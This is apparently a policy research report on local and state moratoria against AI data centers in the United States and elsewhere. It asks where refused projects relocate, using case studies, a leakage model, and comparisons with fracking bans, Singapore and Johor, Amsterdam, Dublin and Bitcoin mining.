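Data Center Watch, part of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Campaigners and reporters quote its figures more often than any others. Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* gives the total for the second quarter of 2025. The 2026 totals appear in Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

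| Quarter | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 20 | About $96 billion |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The projects in the last row made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. SemiAnalysis counts different things, which is why its 2.3 GW figure seems incompatible with this share.

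Data Center Watch includes projects that met opposition in places without any moratorium. It also combines canceled and delayed projects, so a campus that opens six months late adds its full value to the total. Many of the projects were far from construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues give the example of a project in Prince William County, Virginia, from which the developer Compass withdrew. They put it among the many disputed proposals with no equipment on order, no agreement to connect to the grid and no building due in 2026.

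Announced dollars are also hard to convert into capacity. A 1 GW campus costs very roughly $12 billion without its computers and $40 billion with them. At those prices, $130 billion could represent about 11 GW or about 3 GW, depending on whether the developers counted the computers.

Opposition may not be the only cause of the trouble, either. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that Data Center Watch's own report also discusses regulatory requirements, limited utility service and an aging grid. A developer that cannot get electricity may withdraw after a hostile hearing, and residents will appear to have stopped the project even if it was already in difficulty.

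The claim that half of the capacity due in 2026 was late or canceled had even less to do with moratoria. It originated with the research firm Sightline Climate, which reported in February 2026 that developers planned to finish 140 projects that year, totaling 16 GW, and that 30 to 50 percent of them would be delayed. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment as the causes. At the time, Sightline's database contained only nine canceled projects, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

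In April, Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article about the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. The data showed that only about 5 GW of the roughly 12 GW due in the United States that year was under construction. Other outlets then reported that half of the data centers had been delayed or canceled, as Knuhtsen and colleagues recount.

Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute the underlying numbers as well as the headlines. By their count, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. SemiAnalysis expected the country to add 21 GW in 2026, far more than Sightline's total. Knuhtsen and colleagues think that Sightline mainly tracked large, well-publicized projects, which are especially likely to be delayed.

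They also object to forecasts that treat announced capacity as scheduled capacity. Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, announced a 1.2 GW campus but planned to open only 50 MW of it in 2026. Some public estimates counted the full 1.2 GW as due that year, which would make a small delay look very large.

Some projects were late for reasons unrelated to local politics. Nebius's developer in New Jersey had promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025 but had only about 25 running in mid-December, after late deliveries and slow installation. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, reports that another analytics firm, Currence, also thought perhaps half of the projects due in 2026 would be late. Denning cites both access to electricity and local resistance.

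SemiAnalysis and Sightline disagree about how much capacity is late, but neither blames moratoria for most of the delay. If 30 to 50 percent of Sightline's 16 GW slipped, about 5 to 8 GW would be late. SemiAnalysis's figure is only 2.3 GW, even though it also covers later years.

### Where refused projects went next

Neither set of totals shows whether the developer of a stopped project built elsewhere. A few well-documented cases show some possible outcomes, and in three of them the project stayed at its original site.

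In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex and supply water to a 290-acre site outside the city limits, where Beale Infrastructure planned to build a data center campus called Project Blue. But Pima County had already agreed to rezone the land and sell it to Beale, which kept the site and switched to a cooling system that would use much less water. In December state regulators approved a contract for Tucson Electric Power to supply the project with up to 286 megawatts.

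Four months after the refusal, Beale had the same site, a different design and an approved power contract. Getting the contract would have taken much of that time anyway. The refusal changed how much water the campus would use, one of the residents' main complaints, but did not keep the project out of the area.

In September 2025, the local board in Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data center campus by the developer Related Digital. The company and the landowners sued within days, and the township settled in October, which let the project continue on the same land. At the end of the month, OpenAI, Oracle and Related Digital announced the campus as part of Stargate, OpenAI's program of very large data centers. It is to draw about 1.4 GW. A count of local refusals would include Saline Township, although the refusal only delayed the project by little more than a month.

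In October 2025 Microsoft withdrew a plan for a data center on 244 acres in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the region. In January 2026 the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant approved Microsoft's plans for 15 more data center buildings.

Microsoft was already building a large campus in Mount Pleasant and had been buying land there since 2023, so it might have proposed the same 15 buildings even if Caledonia had welcomed it. To show that the project moved a few miles in three months, one would have to know whether Microsoft enlarged or accelerated its plans in Mount Pleasant because of Caledonia.

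AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites a project that crossed the state line from Memphis, an example that is just as ambiguous. The developer was probably xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose gas turbines in Memphis had drawn protests over air pollution. In 2025 xAI acquired a former power plant site across the border in Southaven, Mississippi, and in January 2026 it announced a data center there costing more than $20 billion. But Memphis had not banned xAI, and the company's data centers in the city kept running, so at least part of the Southaven project was growth rather than relocation.

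The 250-megawatt campus planned for Apex, North Carolina, is more likely to be a real loss. Natelli Investments planned six buildings on about 190 acres but withdrew its applications in early 2026. Rogelberg reports that the company cited zoning changes that had delayed construction, and does not mention a replacement site. Natelli may have given up, or it may be looking for land privately.

Some projects stay in place but open much later. Oracle and the developer STACK planned a large campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, with its own gas-fired power supply. In March 2026 the state land office refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land. State environmental officials also postponed their decision on the project's generators and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments and the applicant's plan to amend its filings. Oracle switched from turbines to fuel cells, which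 pollute less but still needed the pipeline. In June the company told investors that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expected 2029. If they are right, the pipeline dispute will have delayed the project by about two years, even though there was no local moratorium.

Six cases are not enough to estimate a leakage rate. Reporters are more likely to follow companies like Microsoft or xAI than a small developer that quietly drops a project, so the best-known cases probably overstate how often projects survive.

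No published study appears to have systematically traced refused data centers to their next sites. Miklian recommends following developers' later proposals and says longer follow-up is needed to tell abandoned projects from those that moved. Such a study would be difficult because companies often look for sites through intermediaries and confidential negotiations, so the same project can reappear under another name. Researchers could start with Miklian's data, which retain the identifiers and dates for projects whose name or operator changed.

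## Whether local restrictions grow into state ones

A developer that loses a site can move only to places that still accept data centers, so each new restriction leaves less room for displacement. In the leakage formula, L = s·e / (s·e + d), each one lowers s, the unrestricted places' share of supply. The table shows L for three values of e, the supply elasticity in those places, with the demand elasticity d held at 0.3.

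| Share of supply still unrestricted (s) | L if e = 0.2 | L if e = 1 | L if e = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The lower rows are rough because the formula is meant for small restrictions. Closing half the market hardly changes the leakage rate if the open places can expand easily (e = 10), but cuts it by about a third if they are already short of power and equipment (e = 0.2).

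Wider coverage also stops more building. If e = 1 and restrictions stop all new building wherever they apply, covering 5 percent of supply lowers the national total by about 1.2 percent. Covering half of supply, ten times as much, lowers the total by about 19 percent, a reduction nearly sixteen times as large.

Refusals may also reduce e, because a developer who expects the next county to refuse as the last one did has less reason to buy land there.

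All this depends on how much supply the restrictions cover, which can be very different from how many places adopt them.

### Fracking bans in New York's towns

Between March 2010 and July 2013, 164 of New York's 994 towns and cities passed ordinances against fracking. *Fuel for Debate* (Dokshin 2017) used the dates of these ordinances to estimate how a town's likelihood of passing one depended on its location, its politics and its neighbors. Each ordinance in a county raised the adoption rate among the county's other towns by 12 percent, so after five ordinances the rate was about three-quarters higher.

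Town officials had good reason to watch each other, because a ban could bring a lawsuit from a gas company. If neighboring towns had already passed bans, officials could borrow their legal argument and feel less exposed.

But the bans spread mainly through places where companies had little interest in drilling. Only three of the 65 communities within ten miles of a proposed well passed an ordinance, or under 5 percent, compared with 16.5 percent statewide. The adoption rate was highest about 40 miles from the nearest proposed well, and nine of the towns that passed ordinances were outside the state's two main shale formations. Many landowners close to the proposed wells hoped for royalties and had formed coalitions to bargain with gas companies. Towns in counties with such a coalition adopted ordinances at less than half the rate of otherwise similar towns.

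Counting ordinances would therefore overestimate how much gas the movement put out of reach, and measuring land area can do the same. Arnold, Nguyen Long and Gottlieb (2016), in *Social Networks and Policy Entrepreneurship*, cite an estimate that local measures closed about 63 percent of New York's Marcellus land to drilling. Dokshin explains that the shale is deep enough only near the Pennsylvania border, so much of that land probably had no gas worth extracting.

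These local measures may well have made it easier for the governor to ban fracking statewide, and Arnold and colleagues also note an argument that the measures effectively made the decision for him. But the state had stopped issuing permits in 2008, two years before the first ordinance in Dokshin's data, and its long review gave campaigners time to lobby one town board after another.

### Copying, campaigning and common causes

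Neighboring governments can adopt the same rule without imitating each other. Dokshin controls for differences in population, education, party vote and distance from the wells, but towns in the same county share other traits that are harder to measure. If people in one county were unusually worried about their water, its towns might pass similar ordinances for that reason, which would look like imitation in the data.

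Arnold and colleagues have more direct evidence of contact between towns. Two lawyers from Ithaca, Helen and David Slottje, traveled the state advising officials on using zoning against fracking. The researchers also surveyed municipal officials and used 931 local newspaper articles to map who dealt with whom in 56 places. Leading opponents of fracking were more successful when they had many contacts and brought newcomers into the debate. Supporters did better with close ties to the main decision makers. However, a winning campaign may attract more press coverage, which would make its leaders look better connected than they were.

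Traveling campaigners make it harder to tell whether towns copied one another or responded to the same causes. A town might never have acted without the Slottjes' advice, even if nobody on its board had looked at what neighboring towns were doing. Supporters of fracking also organized, and municipalities passed nearly 50 measures in favor of it.

The evidence that restrictions spread is thinner for data centers, and Miklian's estimate for neighboring counties that share an opposition group is compatible with no effect. Data center restrictions are more common in counties with a recorded project than in those without one, the reverse of the pattern near New York's proposed gas wells. One likely reason is that a gas company leases land from many owners, while a data center developer deals with only a few, so fewer neighbors stand to gain.

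Policies spread between states too. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim studied more than 700 policies that American states have adopted since the 1950s. Until about 2000, a policy was most likely to spread to nearby states. Since then, political alignment has predicted the spread better than distance has. If data center pauses followed that pattern, states run by one party would adopt them, and developers could still build in a large part of the country.

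New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, paused permits on July 14, 2026, and the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, stopped grid approvals 20 days later. Abbott's order used a different power from Hochul's and, unlike hers, had no minimum size. Both governors were running for reelection and spoke of protecting electricity customers and the grid, so similar pressures in their own states could explain the timing, even if Abbott was not imitating Hochul.

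### From counties to governors

New York's pause, the first to cover a whole state, came from an executive order. In early August, Aton reported that governors and state lawmakers were hesitant to follow New York and that local officials were acting before them. Several state bills had already failed, including the pause that Maine's governor vetoed and a Vermont bill that would have stopped new AI data centers until July 2030. Mesa (2026) reports in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* that lawmakers in more than a dozen states besides New York considered limits.

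| State | Start (2026) | What the state stopped | End or latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | July 14 | Permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more | Up to one year |
| Texas | August 3 | Approval of data center connections to the main grid | Audit report due December 10 |
| Texas | September 21 | State environmental permits | Permitting had resumed by November 16 |
| Oregon | October 9 | Air and water-discharge permits | July 1, 2027 |

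Oregon had earlier frozen sales of state land for data centers.

A governor can impose a pause without waiting for a legislature, and can lift it just as quickly. It is doubtful that Texas counties have the power to declare moratoria, and this may have added to the pressure on Governor Abbott, because residents who could not get a pause from their commissioners could still demand one from the state. Abbott had called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" the previous November. Webb (2026) reports in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* that by the time Abbott halted grid approvals, a Fox News poll had him only one point ahead of his Democratic challenger, Gina Hinojosa.

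### What happened in Texas

The August order came four days before ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, was due to tell developers whether they qualified for "Batch Zero," the first group of large projects that would share the power available through 2032. Projects in later batches might have to wait years for new transmission lines. Officials thought up to 200 GW of projects could qualify but only 65 GW were likely to be built by 2032. ERCOT postponed the process.

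The delay was harder on small developers. An energy investor told Webb that the larger Batch Zero projects were well financed and might be able to wait out the audit. A lawyer said a client was already asking whether it could drop out and recover a fee of $50,000 per megawatt. If small developers leave the queue, larger ones may take the power they would have used, so the pause could change who builds in Texas more than how much is built.

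BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated in August that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to a headline quoted by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. If all of that capacity opened four and a half months late, the time between the August order and the regulators' December meeting, the loss would be about 19 GW-years, spread over several years.

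The order also left ways around it. The law firm Foley & Lardner told clients in *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* that the order might not apply in about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, or to campuses that generated all their own power. A developer could therefore move within the state, or use on-site gas turbines instead of grid electricity.

The September order made both routes harder, because the state's environmental regulator issues the air permits that gas turbines need and the stormwater permits that construction sites need. Some construction permits still went through an automated filing system. After two advocacy groups noticed this in October, the regulator suspended 17 approvals, shut the system down and required paper applications.

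Abbott lost the election on November 3. Ten days later, his office told the regulator that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers would affect nearby communities. Permitting then resumed (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). The pause lasted about eight weeks. One of the first approvals afterward was for a roughly 750-megawatt gas plant to serve a SpaceX data center at Starbase, in the Rio Grande Valley, according to Mesa.

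The audit was still unfinished at the start of December. ERCOT plans to publish the findings on December 10, and the state's utility regulators plan to discuss them a week later. Approvals for grid connections apparently remain on hold until then.

Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and has promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for communities. If she declares one that day, it will last a little over four months if she lifts it when the regular session ends on May 31, or more than seven if she keeps it until new laws take effect on September 1.

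Developers can anticipate this, and they have about nine weeks between the end of Abbott's permit pause and Hinojosa's inauguration to obtain permits. Analysts at TD Cowen, an investment firm, already describe a "lame-duck-permitting push." A moratorium that developers expect usually stops less development than one that surprises them, at least if it exempts projects that already have permits.

### The November votes and the 2028 buildout

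*The 346-GW question* (Chen, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers on November 3 and favored restrictions in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. The places that voted are not a random sample, because questions tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized.

Seven in ten Americans told Gallup in March that they opposed an AI data center in their own area. Someone who gives that answer might be satisfied if the project went to another state. Dokshin distinguishes this attitude from opposition to an industry anywhere. The second kind became more important in New York as fracking turned into a national issue, and Democratic-leaning towns adopted ordinances at a rising rate, even some with no prospect of drilling.

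Data centers seem to be becoming a national issue in the same way. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governorship after campaigning for a statewide pause.

SemiAnalysis estimated in October that local restrictions were delaying 2.3 GW of capacity. Much more capacity is at stake in the states. The firm expects Texas alone to supply roughly 18 GW in 2028, close to 30 percent of the 62.2 GW it forecasts for the country.

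Barkin and colleagues looked at 13 states that account for 70 percent of the expected additions. Ten were electing governors, and nine of the 20 major-party nominees wanted a pause on new construction, split about evenly between the parties. If a pause supporter won in every state where one was running, those states would contain about 30 GW of the capacity planned for 2028. If the less restrictive candidate won each race, the figure would still be 5.7 GW, mostly because both nominees in Ohio and both in Oregon supported a pause.

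Hinojosa's victory adds Texas to the lower figure, raising it to about 24 GW before counting Georgia. Much of that capacity may still open on time if the projects do not need state permits during a pause.

The loss from a pause depends heavily on how long it lasts. If all of the roughly 18 GW due in Texas in 2028 slipped by eight weeks, the length of Abbott's permit pause, the country would lose less than 3 GW-years. A further delay of seven months would add more than 10 GW-years to that loss. Little of the stopped capacity could move to other states within a few months, so most of the early loss would come from delay.

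### Pauses that end in conditions

A state pause, like many local ones, can end with rules that let building continue. The governor's office said New York would use its pause to write a "nation-leading regulatory framework." Officials writing such rules can use existing guidance. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) draws on 17 published guides to data center policy from governments, researchers and advocacy groups.

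Barkin and colleagues worry much less about conditions than about pauses. A developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change a cooling system and then build, but it can do nothing to get a permit from a state that has stopped issuing them. Some companies are already adapting to likely requirements. Amazon and Google have begun to give up the nondisclosure agreements that kept local officials from discussing projects, and several more developers committed to Abbott's standards for data centers within a week of his August order, according to Patel (2026), in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*.

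The Texas pause also seems to have given regulators information they could not get before. Only 17 percent of data centers had answered a mandatory state survey on water use, and fewer than 30 percent had answered a voluntary one from the utility regulators. When grid approvals depended on the audit, ERCOT received answers for 433 of 465 projects, or 93 percent. The surveys went to different groups, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but a developer waiting for a grid connection had a much stronger reason to reply.

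Some conditions would mainly raise costs. Hinojosa wants developers to hire licensed union labor and show that households will not pay more for power or water. Since winning, she has said she doesn't hate data centers, only the way they take advantage of Texas. She also wants to end their subsidies. Twenty-three state senators, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee, support repealing the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. Repeal could send some projects to other states even without a ban.

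She also wants communities to have a say in whether and how data centers are built there, which could restrict building more. If the legislature gave Texas counties the power to refuse projects, developers could have fewer places to build after the state moratorium ended than they had before it began.

A pause meant to set conditions for a technology's use can still end in a ban, as New York's fracking review did. *Policy Expansion in Local Government Environmental Policy Making*, a study of the state's municipalities between 2008 and 2012, found that a first measure on fracking could help campaigners win stronger ones. Data center companies have more influence and money than the gas companies that wanted to drill in New York, but they also need many more approvals, from governments that have recently learned that refusing is popular.

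Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, voted to pause new applications, according to a September DCD report linked in the publication's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. A lasting limit there would reduce supply far more than hundreds of pauses in counties without projects.

New York's and Oregon's pauses are both due to end by mid-July 2027. A campus that still lacks its permits by then will probably miss a planned early 2028 opening, even if the rules that replace the pauses are easy to meet.

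## Where displaced computing capacity goes

A developer that loses a site or does not want to wait out a state's pause must find land, power, cooling and fiber elsewhere, but it can compromise on some of these more easily than on others.

### What ties a data center to a place

*The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates what several features of a location are worth. It models a 100-megawatt AI data center in the United States worth about $10 billion over twelve years.

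| Change | Loss in value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | 550 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Opening three months late | 178 |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | 60 |

The model depends on many debatable assumptions, so the order is more reliable than the amounts. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the capital cost and have similar prices everywhere, so cheap land or labor is only a small advantage. A developer should be willing to pay more for power, or give up a tax break, to open a year sooner. Refused projects will therefore tend to go wherever power is available first.

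Distance from users matters for some kinds of computing. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber and back, which a stock trader would notice but a person waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would not. No customers are waiting while a model is trained, so the campus can be far from any city, though its chips have to be close together because they constantly exchange results. Serving users is more tied to a place, partly because some customers need fast responses and partly because laws or contracts may require their data to stay in a particular country.

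AI companies have also become less demanding about reliability. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of Meta's own AI data centers have an uptime target of only 99 percent and no backup generators. A company that can tolerate several days of outages a year can build in places that are not reliable enough for a bank's data center.

### Singapore and Johor

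Singapore's pause on new data centers is the usual example of computing capacity moving across a border. The government approved 14 data centers with 768 MW of capacity in the five years before February 2021, compared with 307 MW in the previous five years, according to the trade ministry's answer to parliament, *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). In 2019 the government told the industry it was pausing both the release of state land for data centers and their development on existing state land. It did not acknowledge the pause publicly until late 2020, according to BeBeez.

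Projects with earlier approval went ahead. JLL's *APPD Market Report Article* shows that several data centers opened in 2021 and 2022. Singapore had about 1,000 MW of data center capacity in 2021, according to MTI's *Written reply to PQ on data centres*, and more than 1,400 MW by February 2026, according to the digital ministry (MDDI, 2026).

Johor, the Malaysian state just across the water, had almost no data centers when the pause began. The figures below come from W.Media's *Johor* for 2021, AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) for 2024, BeBeez for 2025 and TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026) for 2026. AMRO monitors East and Southeast Asian economies. The sources draw on different trackers, so the changes between dates are approximate.

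| Date | Johor's operating capacity (MW) |
|---|---|
| Start of 2021 | 10 |
| 2024 | 397 |
| July 2025 | 487 |
| 2026 | 1,110 |

A widely quoted total of more than 1,500 MW for 2024 includes projects that were still at an early stage.

The pause clearly sent some projects to Johor, but it cannot explain all of this growth. Because approvals stopped in 2019, Singapore must have granted most of its 768 MW in three or four years. Three more years at that pace would have added roughly 575 to 770 MW. Johor already has more than that in operation and another 8,542 MW in its pipeline. The displaced capacity could be larger than this estimate, since Singapore might have approved more as demand for AI grew, and it continued to limit data centers after 2022 under conditions that AMRO thinks suit large cloud companies poorly. But Singapore is a small island that imposed the pause because data centers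 were already using so much power and water, so it would probably never have made room for 8 GW more.

AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) describes Johor as a US$35 billion beneficiary of Singapore's pause, which seems to credit the pause with investment that had several causes. AMRO lists cheap electricity, plentiful water, a low risk of earthquakes, tax incentives and Malaysia's appeal to both American and Chinese companies. Johor could also use Singapore's undersea cables and skilled workers, as it could have without the pause.

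The move took years. Johor's first data center opened in 2020, but the Chinese operator GDS did not break ground on its campus there until April 2022. Its former international arm, now called DayOne, runs that campus. *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI's growth, used satellite images and company statements to follow the campus's second phase, which supports large-scale AI. Land clearing began in June 2023, the first 50 MW was running by the end of 2024, and capacity reached 473 MW in October 2026. Most of the AI computing there therefore arrived long after Singapore ended its pause.

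Johor now limits data centers too. It rejected about 30 percent of the applications it received between June and October 2024, mostly because operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably. In November 2025 officials asked investors to halt water-cooled expansions until mid-2027, according to Kamil's *Johor Data Centres Told To Postpone Expansions Until 2027* (2025). The state also stopped approving two categories of data center that use especially large amounts of water, as The Star's *Malaysia's data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries* (2025) reported.

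By November 2026, Johor had approved only 21 million of the 73 million liters of treated water a day that developers had requested, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026). AMRO estimates that 100 MW of water-cooled capacity uses about 4.2 million liters a day, so the approved water would supply about 500 MW. Developers can avoid this limit by using treated wastewater or closed cooling systems, as some in Johor already do, but they still need power. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that power lines had become the main constraint on the state's growth, according to TechRepublic.

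Some investors are already looking beyond Johor. A property analyst told AsiaOne that interest in Thailand was growing, and another company plans a 360 MW AI data center on the Indonesian island of Batam, near Singapore. Johor's restrictions may therefore displace some of the same demand that Singapore's pause displaced.

### Amsterdam and Dublin

On July 12, 2019, Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer halted new data centers for a year. The Dutch Data Center Association told the industry in *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* that projects with pending permits could continue and that nearby towns such as Almere and Haarlem remained open. A developer could therefore have moved a new project a few miles away.

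Amsterdam's data center moratorium seems to have sent much of the demand abroad. DCD's *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam's data center moratorium* reports a trade group's conclusion that the halt caused international demand for large blocks of data center space to fall sharply and move to other parts of Europe. The Netherlands had 189 data centers in 2019 and 187 in 2023. *Demand for AI and data processing is growing exponentially*, from the property company CBRE, also describes investors turning to other European markets after the decision surprised them.

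The association represents companies that opposed the halt, and a count of buildings is a poor measure of capacity. Amsterdam's grid was also running short of power, and in 2022 the national government restricted very large data centers across most of the country. DC Byte's *Amsterdam* reports that development picked up when the halt ended in 2020, but at a slower rate than before. Haarlemmermeer then limited further growth to 550 megavolt-amperes, roughly 550 MW, through 2030, with no additional space after that, according to Stibbe's *Increasing control of data centre locations*. The effect of the one-year pause is hard to separate from that of these lasting limits.

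Ireland stopped data center growth around Dublin without declaring a moratorium. In November 2021 the energy regulator told grid companies to offer a data center a connection only if it was consistent with the electricity system's needs. The regulator maintained that a moratorium was not appropriate, but its criteria were strict enough to have the same effect, according to *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, a note by the law firm William Fry.

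Data centers' power use kept rising despite the restriction, because operators with existing connections continued to fill their buildings. Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that data centers' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024. The restriction was stopping projects that would have opened later, so the rise in electricity use during those years did not mean it had failed.

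Ireland's regulator reopened grid connections to data centers in December 2025. Large new data centers must have generators or batteries that can meet their full demand, according to Energy Connects' *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers*. They must also be in areas where the grid has spare capacity and match 80 percent of their annual demand with renewable energy investments in Ireland, according to DC Byte's *Ireland reopens the grid for data centres* (2026). These conditions may send projects to other parts of Ireland or to countries with looser requirements.

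### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Computing has moved much faster than this. Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that make enormous numbers of guesses, and they earn new coins for correct ones. China's government announced a crackdown on mining in May 2021, and several provinces ordered miners to shut down in June. The network's computing rate fell from roughly 180 quintillion guesses a second in mid-May to about 90 quintillion in early July. It returned to its May level by December, five months after the low.

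The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated where the machines were.

| Country | April 2021 (%) | August 2021 (%) | January 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46 | 0 | 21 |
| United States | 17 | 35 | 38 |
| Kazakhstan | 8 | 18 | 13 |
| Russia | 7 | 11 | 5 |

Mining in China almost certainly continued through August, even though the estimates show it stopping and then suddenly resuming. Those estimates rely on internet addresses, and the Cambridge researchers thought many Chinese miners had hidden theirs by connecting through other countries. The January figures suggest that miners in China were still running about half as much computing power as before the ban.

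Bitcoin's design helped the recovery. The network issues about the same number of coins each day however many machines are running, so when half the machines went offline, the rest earned about twice as much. The demand elasticity in the leakage formula is therefore 1, because miners as a group earn the same amount however much computing they supply. Leakage could still be high because owners of idle machines were eager to plug them in anywhere. The price of Bitcoin also roughly doubled between July and November 2021, which attracted new machines, so some of the recovery was growth unrelated to the ban.

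AI campuses cannot move as quickly as cryptocurrency mining operations. A mining machine is about the size of a shoebox, cools itself with fans, needs only a modest internet connection and can stop at any time. Its owner can fly it to another country and plug it in at a warehouse with spare power. AI chips run in heavy racks, often with liquid cooling and thousands of cables between them, and need a purpose-built building. The largest AI sites take nearly two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

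Larger data centers are also harder to relocate, because far fewer places can supply the power they need. The 14 data centers that Singapore approved before its pause averaged 55 MW. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) quotes an analyst who says some new ones need 2 GW.

A refusal usually comes before a data center's chips arrive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that suppliers typically deliver chips at the end of construction, so a company that loses a site can install them in another building if it has one.

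### Chips or power?

If chips are the scarcest input, refusing a site does little to reduce the world's computing capacity, because the chips go to another site, as with transformers. The reduction is larger if sites with power are scarcer than chips.

Companies' spending on power is good evidence that powered sites are scarce. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 GW of firm orders for equipment to generate power at AI data centers, including about 20 GW ordered in the second quarter of 2026. An off-grid plant typically costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing. Companies would have little reason to spend that if they could easily get a grid connection.

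AI companies can afford to pay for a power plant because computing earns so much. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of computing capacity can bring an AI company $100 billion a year from customers, enough to pay for the plant in less than three weeks. Even at a tenth of that revenue, the plant would pay for itself in six months.

The grid is unlikely to catch up soon. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that by 2027 the United States will have no generating capacity for large new users beyond the reserves that grids need. They expect on-site plants to power well over half of new American data centers from 2028. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells these forecasts, but Microsoft, one of the largest buyers of chips, has described the same problem. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips in storage because it lacked powered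 buildings for them.

There is also evidence that chips are scarce. In January 2026, C. C. Wei, the head of the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, told investors that customers had described TSMC's output as their bottleneck, ahead of power. A US rule published in the Federal Register that month lets exporters seek permission to sell some advanced chips to China, but only if American customers have enough and the sales do not take factory capacity away from them. That condition would be unnecessary if chips were plentiful. In June, Phillips-Robins and colleagues described chips sitting in warehouses for lack of power as a problem that might develop later, which suggests it was not yet common.

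Both accounts can be right, because a single company may be short of power while the world is short of chips. If Microsoft loses a site and cannot use its chips on time, a rival with a finished building may buy them or receive its own order sooner. Microsoft then has less computing capacity, but the world total hardly changes. On the 2026 evidence, refusing one site probably reduces that total only a little, though refusing many large sites at once would reduce it more.

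On-site power should make moving easier, because a developer no longer needs a place where the grid has spare capacity. But by the end of 2026 it will supply only about 3 GW of operating computing capacity in the United States, compared with the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expects the country to add this year. On-site power also needs gas, equipment and an air permit. GE Vernova is sold out of large turbines through 2028, though developers can use smaller engines from other manufacturers.

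Air permits give developers another reason to cross a border. xAI's Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, a few hundred meters from the state line, but its power plant is across the line on a site the company bought in Southaven, Mississippi. Holbrook and colleagues explain that this put the air permit outside the authority of the county that had permitted the turbines for xAI's first Memphis data center. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to a year without an air permit, and in March 2026 it approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant.

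A fall in total computing capacity would not necessarily reduce the amount available for the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing probably goes to other uses. If sites with electricity became scarcer, the leading AI companies could outbid other users, who would then absorb much of the loss.

### The likely destinations

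Other American states are the most likely destination for a project that one state refuses. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* covers 99 large AI sites with a combined 15.7 GW of computing capacity. The five largest account for 28 percent of that capacity, and each is in a different state.

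| Site | State | Computing capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 1,246 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon and Anthropic) | Indiana | 1,037 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | 824 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | Ohio | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Georgia | 636 |

Texas has 15 of the sites, more than any other state, so its eight-week permit freeze in 2026 affected the state that the developers of many refused projects would otherwise have considered first.

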